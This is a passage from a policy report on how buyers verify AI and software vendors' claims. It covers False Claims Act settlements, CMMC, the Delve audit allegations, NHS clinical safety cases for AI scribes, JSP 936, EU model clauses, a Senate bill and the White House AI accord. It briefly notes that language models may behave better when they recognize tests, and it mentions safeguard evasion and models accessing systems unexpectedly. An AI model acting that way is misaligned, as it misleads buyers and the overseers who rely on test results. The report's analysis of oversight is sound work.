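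The department asked companies for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses provide less support for the department's argument about costs. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Some companies complained about the price of outside assessments, but many others pointed to software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and confusion about which information to protect. Contractors have had to meet the security requirements behind many of these costs for years, so suspending the outside assessment saves them little unless they also stop meeting the requirements.

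Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create CMMC, opposes loosening the standard. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), she argues for improving the program. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys from August 2026 that support her concern. They found that contractors have become more confident of their compliance without becoming equally able to prove it. The surveys came from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell compliance products or services and benefit if contractors worry about this gap.

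By the end of October, a task force had suggested more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and perhaps a narrower restart of phase two. The department had not approved any of these ideas. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reports that in July, department officials declined to rule out canceling CMMC altogether.

### How a false attestation becomes a debt

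All the settlements above arose under the False Claims Act. The act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly obtains government money through false claims.

Suppose the vendor of the military hospital's assistant attests that the assistant invents a drug dose in at most one summary out of 1,000. Its own tests show a rate of 20 in 1,000. The vendor sends its invoices anyway, and the hospital pays. To win under the Act, the government would have to show four things:

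- The vendor made a claim for federal money, or caused someone else to make one.
- The claim depended on a false statement, here the stated error rate.
- The vendor knew that the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly ignored the risk.
- The statement was material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay.

The vendor's internal tests would be strong evidence of what it knew. A vendor that had tested carefully and reached the wrong answer would have a good defense, because the Act does not punish honest mistakes. This defense could matter a great deal for language models that recognize tests, because a model can learn to behave better during tests without anyone at the company intending it. At eClinicalWorks, by contrast, somebody would have had to type in the 16 codes. If the vendor of such a model honestly believed the test results, the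 hospital might have no claim under the Act, even though its doctors had relied on a false figure.

Materiality depends partly on the buyer. In its memo on "woke AI", the White House told agencies to make the memo's requirements material to payment, which makes it harder for a vendor to argue that they were unimportant. But if a hospital discovers the invented doses and keeps paying without complaint, the vendor has a good argument that the error rate didn't matter much.

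Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The government may then take over the case, as it did with eClinicalWorks. Whistleblowers started three of the cases described here:

| Company | Whistleblower | Whistleblower's share | What the settlement establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | A software technician who had worked for New York City | About $30 million of $155 million | Nothing about liability |
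| Illumina | A former director at the company | $1.9 million of $9.8 million | Nothing about liability, and the company denies the allegations |
| MORSECORP | The company's head of security | $851,000 of $4.6 million | The facts that the company admitted |

Each whistleblower received a little under a fifth of the payment. Such rewards partly make up for buyers' weak checks, since an employee may know about a false attestation years before an auditor does. However, whistleblowers usually come forward after the government has paid for the product and people have used it.

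The Act can also apply to companies that do not sell to the government. eClinicalWorks did not collect the incentive payments, but the government alleged that its false certification had caused healthcare providers to claim them. A private hospital's AI vendor could face a similar case if federal money depended on the vendor's attestation. If no federal money is involved, the hospital has to rely on its contract or on state law. Texas used state law against Pieces Technologies over the error rate the company advertised.

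Defense contractors may face more of these cases now that the Pentagon has suspended outside assessments. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) argues that contractors' own statements will receive more scrutiny when nobody else has verified them. The threat of a case could make companies more careful about their scores. It could also discourage a company from hiring a consultant, because a report like MORSECORP's makes it much harder to claim ignorance. A company that avoids such a report on purpose can still be liable, but the government then has to prove why the company didn't look.

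AI vendors have more and more reason to pay attention to the Act. The potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023, according to Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*. They warn that vendors competing for this money with little oversight may misrepresent what their products can do. None of the settlements described here concerned a language model's answers. In a case closer to a faked acceptance test, the engineering company Tetra Tech EC paid $57 million in a 2026 settlement over allegations that it had falsified radiological test data from a former naval shipyard in San Francisco, according to GRC Report's *DOJ Secures $61.2 Million in False Claims Act Settlements*.

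### Why precise promises are easier to enforce

When a promise is precise, it is easier to prove that it was false and that the vendor knew it. In MORSECORP's case, the government could compare 104 with −142. If the company had instead promised "reasonable security", its lawyers could have argued that a small firm with 24 controls had made reasonable efforts, and both sides would have needed experts to debate what "reasonable" meant.

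If a contract for an AI scribe allows two invented facts per 1,000 notes and says how to count them, a federal hospital that finds 15 per 1,000 has clear evidence of a breach. If the vendor also attested to the limit while holding test results that showed 15, the government has a good case under the False Claims Act. The "reasonable efforts" standard for accuracy in GSA's clause would be much harder to enforce, since a vendor can make a real effort and still sell a poor scribe.

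Broad statements can still lead to liability. Illumina allegedly claimed to follow recognized standards, which is less precise than reporting a score, and it paid more than twice as much as MORSECORP. The size of a payment doesn't reliably show how strong a case was, though, because it also depends on how much the government spent and what each side would risk at trial.

A precise promise can also be too narrow. The eClinicalWorks requirement covered any drug code in the database, and the test used 16 of them. The government could therefore argue that software with only those 16 codes did not meet the requirement. If the rule had required correct answers only on the 16 test codes, typing them into the software would have satisfied it. Similarly, if a hospital's contract only requires the scribe to pass on 300 named records, a vendor can comply by training the scribe on those records. The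 hospital can protect itself by applying its error limit to all notes in everyday use and treating the acceptance test as a sample.

### Delve and the nearly identical audit reports

Whether an outside firm's certificate is more reliable than a company's own statement depends on the firm. In March 2026, anonymous former customers of Delve, a startup that automates security compliance, accused it of faking the evidence behind its customers' certificates. The group, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* that the company had invented records of board meetings and tests and had written the auditors' conclusions. Delve had marketed help with HIPAA compliance as well as SOC 2 audits.

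The group relied on a leaked spreadsheet. It said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical mistakes, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the accusations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. In April its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve removed some audit firms from its network and offered customers new audits and penetration tests for free, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP.

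Delve's explanation, that the reports share templates, could account for much of the repeated text, since auditors describe similar tests in similar language. But templates cannot explain conclusions written before anyone had done the tests, if that allegation is true. The results should also vary more than the descriptions, because among several hundred startups an auditor would expect some to have forgotten to close a former employee's account. However, the accusations come from an anonymous group and are not findings by a court or regulator.

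Several of Delve's customers sell AI products. One of them, the company behind LiteLLM, had obtained two security certifications through Delve. LiteLLM is software that connects programs to different language models, and attackers later put malware that steals passwords and other credentials into its open-source version. The company then said it would get new certifications through another firm and auditor, according to AIChief's *AI Gateway LiteLLM Cuts Ties with Controversial Delve*. The attack does not show that the certificates were false, since attackers can also compromise a well-run company, and it is unclear whether a better audit would have prevented it.

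A hospital would have had little chance of noticing the similarities between these reports, because it would have seen only one of them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that rely on flawed certificates may face liability themselves. Hospitals could reduce the risk by sharing reports with each other where confidentiality terms allow it, or by asking the auditor for the raw results of a few tests, such as the list of accounts examined and the date each former employee lost access.

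### Do certified companies have fewer failures?

Failures among certified companies do not prove that certification is useless, because it may have prevented many other breaches. A certifier can reasonably cite a low breach rate among its customers, but companies that seek a certificate differ from those that don't, and that difference alone can produce a low rate.

Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of a breach each year and careless ones have a 4% chance, with or without a certificate. Careful companies are more likely to apply. The results could look like this (the numbers are invented):

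| Group | Share of careful companies | Breaches per year |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 80% | 1.6% |
| Not certified | 30% | 3.1% |

The certified companies have about half as many breaches as the uncertified ones, although the certificate has prevented none. A hospital could still use it to identify careful vendors. But if the hospital required every vendor to get one, the careless companies would apply too, and the difference in breaches between certified and uncertified companies would disappear.

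A useful certificate can also look worthless because of which companies get certified. Companies that hold valuable data may be more likely both to seek certification and to attract attackers. Certified companies may also keep better logs and so discover breaches that others miss. A fairer study would compare similar companies before and after some of them were required to get certified, using the same method to look for breaches in both groups.

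The False Claims Act cases have the opposite bias because they involve companies that a whistleblower or an audit had already exposed. They can't be used to estimate how many contractors report false scores. The Pentagon could find out by choosing contractors at random for its government-led assessments. If it assessed 200 and found that 30 had overstated their scores by at least 50 points, it could estimate that 10% to 20% of self-scoring contractors had done the same.

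## Do other contract designs ask for stronger evidence?

Certificates, scores and acceptance tests rarely show why a result makes a system safe enough for the buyer's own purpose. Some public buyers also ask for that explanation. England's health service and the UK defense ministry both use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

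For example, the claim that an AI scribe is safe enough for outpatient clinics might depend on three smaller claims: that the scribe seldom records a wrong dose, that doctors catch most of the wrong doses, and that the hospital would notice if either changed. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic who doubts that doctors catch mistakes knows which evidence to ask for.

### Two safety cases for one AI scribe

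England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or practice that uses it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The manufacturer must keep clinical safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained to manage the risks of software. The buyer must check that the manufacturer has met its standard and then assess the risks itself, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*.

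The hospital's evidence then comes from both the company and the hospital itself. The company knows how its scribe tends to fail across many customers, while the hospital knows how noisy its emergency room is and how its patients speak.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the standards to scribes. The buyer writes a safety case, a monitoring plan and a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could lead to harm and what the hospital does about each. The buyer should also ask for the supplier's safety case and rates of errors and omissions. It should then collect and analyze its own monitoring data and compare them with the supplier's figures. US hospital accreditors, by contrast, look mainly at how a hospital manages AI in general.

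The standards have become more important for simple scribes. In June 2025 NHS England's position was that any scribe that summarizes consultations had to be at least a Class I medical device, according to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors. In July 2026 the medical device regulator decided that some scribes that only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes are not medical devices, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). Makers of medical devices must by law monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. If a scribe is not a medical device, the hospital has to rely mostly on its contract and on the safety standards, which cover all digital products in the health service.

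### A wrong dose, from log entry to residual risk

Suppose a doctor in an English hospital says "fifteen milligrams" of morphine and the scribe writes "fifty". A hazard log deals with this in roughly the order that the AI and Digital Regulations Service describes for medical devices: analyze the risk, evaluate it, control it, and report what remains. The entry might look like this (the numbers are invented):

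| Part of the entry | What the hospital writes | Evidence it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A note gives the wrong dose | Mistakes found in the pilot |
| Cause | The scribe mishears a number | Notes compared with recordings |
| Possible harm | Another doctor prescribes from the note, and the patient gets an overdose | Clinicians' judgment and past incidents |
| Initial risk | 20 wrong doses per 10,000 notes | A local test |
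| First control | Software compares each dose with the patient's prescriptions and highlights differences | A test with planted wrong doses |
| Second control | The doctor checks the note before signing | The share of planted mistakes that doctors catch |
| Residual risk | 2 wrong doses per 10,000 notes | A monthly check of signed notes |

If the scribe writes 100,000 notes a year that mention a dose, 200 of them will start out with the wrong dose. The software catches 75% of these, which leaves 50. Doctors catch 60% of the rest, so 20 wrong doses a year reach the record.

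This calculation could be too optimistic, because the mistakes that the software misses may also be harder for doctors to notice, for instance when the patient has no earlier prescription to compare against. If doctors catch only 20% of them, 40 wrong doses remain instead of 20.

The hospital then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It might accept 20 wrong doses if a check found more in notes that doctors typed themselves. Or it could add a control, such as making the scribe leave every dose blank for the doctor to insert from the prescribing system. This would remove most of the hazard but use up some of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

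In a safety case, the hospital has to choose the limit itself and defend it. NHS England gives 99.9% as an example target for uptime, the share of time that a scribe is available, but gives no similar figure for wrong or missing facts. The hospital could also list "the doctor reviews the note" as its only control, with no evidence that doctors catch errors. The log is of little use unless someone reads it critically and objects to gaps like this.

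### Enforcement, updates and small practices

Outside checks on these documents are weak. NHS England runs a national registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England does only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses no supplier, so a supplier could be listed with a complete but unconvincing safety case. In January 2025, a council of clinical safety officers warned that patients could be endangered because healthcare organizations had failed to comply with the standards, according to a Digital Health report carried by Mediformatica.

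NHS England heard similar complaints in 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers that year. Participants consistently considered enforcement of the standards insufficient, and every group found gaps in their coverage of subjects such as AI. But all the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and concluded that no existing standard could replace them. Health organizations currently have to "have regard to" the standards, which is a fairly weak duty. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to bind both these organizations and their software suppliers. A consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

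The standards also date from when companies typically finished a system before delivering it. They still apply to version upgrades, according to a health minister's 2024 letter, quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*. In the morphine example, if a new model misheard three times as many doses and the controls stayed the same, 60 wrong doses a year would remain. The hospital needs to know about the new model before it can reopen the log entry. In its July 2026 letter, NHS England therefore told hospital boards to make sure their contracts let them monitor performance and address risks, including when the AI model is updated.

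All this is a lot of work for a small buyer. Chueng's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* lists ten steps for a family practice that wants a scribe. The steps include appointing a lead, training that person as a clinical safety officer, completing the DCB0160 documents, and writing a policy on scribes. A practice with three doctors faces most of the same steps as a large hospital. It can't avoid them by running a pilot either, since NHS England limits pilots to four months and still expects suppliers to comply.

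Practices can ask their regional health board for help, and NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases during 2026 and 2027. These examples could save a small practice weeks of work, but they also make it easy for many practices to copy the same entry about wrong doses without checking whether their own doctors catch the mistakes.

### The UK defense ministry's JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936 Part 1, version 1.1, November 2024) sets rules for every British defense project that includes AI. The ministry describes the document as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely. Teams must identify the hazards that the AI introduces and include its particular safety risks in the wider safety case. They must also test how the AI behaves in the conditions it was designed for, at the edges of those conditions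 and outside them.

After an update, British teams must test both new and existing behavior, which is more than the notice that GSA's clause requires. One reason is "catastrophic forgetting", in which further training makes a model lose an ability. For example, a model that learned to summarize drone footage might get worse at reading maps.

JSP 936 also requires the same level of confidence in AI that the ministry buys as in AI that it develops itself. A supplier that uses third-party software must offer "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the product. A firm that licensed a language model would therefore have to explain why it trusts a model whose training it never saw. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free," and the ministry may bear some of that cost if its own team has to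 fill gaps in a supplier's evidence.

The ministry suggests that a team can set a limit by arguing that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. If human planners choose a dangerous route for one convoy in 1,000, the AI should do so no more often. This is a sensible standard, but it requires measuring how often human planners choose dangerous routes. If the ministry cannot assure a system well enough and the risk is too high, it must not adopt the system.

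In its cover note, the ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet the requirements should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This lets useful research continue, but it also lets a project go ahead with an incomplete argument. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence. They concluded that it provides a foundation but needs better methods and guidance.

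The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military aircraft, warned that some of AI's risks may be "difficult to quantify" in a system's overall safety case. For now, the only general solution it sees is in the design of the surrounding system. For instance, ordinary software could reject any command from an AI pilot to fly below a set altitude. The safety case would then depend mainly on that software, which engineers know how to verify.

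American researchers have proposed something similar to the British approach. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2025 paper on US defense, calls for an assurance plan that explains how a team will maintain its evidence for as long as the system is in use.

### The EU's model clauses

European public buyers can attach ready-made AI terms to their contracts. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) follows the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document. Its page *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* has the February 2025 version and a lighter version for AI that isn't high-risk.

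The supplier produces nearly all the evidence. It tests the system against limits defined in advance, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and formally assesses its own product. The buyer can ask for tests in its own environment. It can also audit the supplier once a year, with interviews and visits, and publish the audit's conclusions. If the supplier doesn't fix defects by a reasonable deadline, it is in default.

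The audit right is much stronger than anything in a business associate agreement (BAA), but the buyer has to pay its own auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs. A town that spends €30,000 a year on an AI system is unlikely to spend another €40,000 on auditing it. Because buyers may publish the conclusions, several towns could share one audit if they use the system in similar ways.

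The supplier must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A supplier that planned regular model updates from the start could argue that none of them counts. It would still have to keep the system compliant throughout the contract and correct any failure, but the buyer might have to find the failure first.

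The buyer must also supply the most important number, the required accuracy. The annex on accuracy contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells called the first version of the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell" and found that the 2025 update changed little. He argues that only a few highly skilled buyers could fill in the annexes well, and that those buyers would probably have written similar terms anyway. Other buyers will tend to accept whatever the supplier proposes.

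The criticism is fair, although no single figure could suit both an AI scribe and software that sorts job applications. A buyer with a blank annex to fill in can at least see that it needs a figure. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of worked-out options for the annexes, which would help small buyers more. There is already plenty of general guidance. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, drew on 37 British and EU documents, 30 of them from 2024 or later.

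Contracts may matter more in Europe for the next year because the legal duties for high-risk AI are being delayed. CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a provisional agreement under which these duties would apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until then, a buyer that wants this evidence has to ask for it in the contract.

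### A Senate bill for the largest contractors

The recent U.S. proposals rely more on reports and audits than on safety cases. An October 2026 bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for AI companies with defense deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

These companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, past evasions of safeguards, and cases in which a model acted on its own in worrying ways. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior.

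Regular certification might have exposed MORSECORP's false security score sooner. A company that repeated a false statement every 90 days would find it harder to call the mistake an oversight. Reports of bad behavior could also help the Pentagon's testers choose what to test.

But the companies would write all this evidence themselves, and the seven days would start only when a company discovered that a problem was material. GSA's clause has much the same weakness. The bill is mainly about security, and Vincent mentions no requirement to report how often a model gets ordinary facts wrong.

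The threshold would spare small vendors the cost, though a small company's targeting software could be more dangerous than a large company's office chatbot. It might also be unclear which vendors are above the threshold. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements set only a maximum value, so a vendor's status could depend on whether the rules count that maximum or the money spent.

### The White House accord's auditors

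On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It isn't a purchase contract, so an agency can't withhold payment if a company breaks it. But an agency could ask to see the audit report before it buys a model.

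In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

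Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They also don't yet have much to audit against, because the companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

The planned controls do cover behavior. They are supposed to monitor models' alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An audit of these controls could give a buyer information that FedRAMP doesn't, since a model can misuse its access without an outside attacker.

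How much the audits reveal will depend on what the companies ask for. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. A company could ask its auditor to measure how often its internal monitors miss bad behavior, or merely to confirm that the monitors exist. Still, a voluntary first round could help develop a method for auditing a model's alignment, since nobody has agreed on one yet. The accord also leaves open whether its steps could become law.

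Audit firms want rules for auditors as well. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Both work for firms that could gain business from stricter rules. Even so, the accusations against Delve show why a buyer might worry about cheap audits.

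### Who writes the evidence and who pays

| Design | Who writes the evidence | Who can challenge it | What an update triggers | Cost to small buyers and vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS standards | Supplier and buyer | The buyer's clinical safety officer | A new look at the hazards | High for a small practice, which needs training, documents and monitoring |
| JSP 936 | Supplier and ministry team | The ministry | Tests of old and new behavior | High for a small supplier that is new to defense |
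| EU clauses | Supplier | The buyer or its auditor | A new assessment, if the change is substantial | The buyer pays for audits, and the supplier usually gets no extra fee for complying |
| Senate bill | Contractor | The Pentagon | A new certification within 90 days | No direct cost to vendors below the threshold |
| White House accord | Company and the auditor it hires | A committee of the company's board | Nothing specified in the published dates | No direct cost, and small buyers could benefit if the reports become public |

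### The Nimrod crash

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refueling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his official 2009 review of the crash.

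Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality and missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved but gave the impression that the work was complete. The arrangement gave both QinetiQ, the independent adviser, and the ministry a chance to challenge the safety case, but QinetiQ failed to examine it properly and the ministry accepted it.

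Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed shorter ones called "risk cases", proportionate to the danger and written by people who know the system instead of outside consultants. The Ministry of Defence also kept safety cases, and its current safety policy has a chapter on them, *Element 4* (2024). The crash shows that a long and expensive safety case can miss a fatal hazard, but a single crash can't show how often safety cases fail.

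The engineer Nancy Leveson objects that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe. A hazard log partly addresses this because it starts from possible harm. A hospital could go further by paying someone outside the project to try to disprove the safety case, for example by finding wrong doses that both the software and the doctors miss.

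Staff using an AI scribe could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake on a smaller scale. After a year without a known injury, they may assume the scribe is safe and stop comparing its notes with recordings. The log would still list the doctor's review as a control, even if the vendor had replaced the model four times since anyone last measured how many mistakes doctors catch. A buyer can check for this by comparing the dates of the model updates with those of the evidence in the log.
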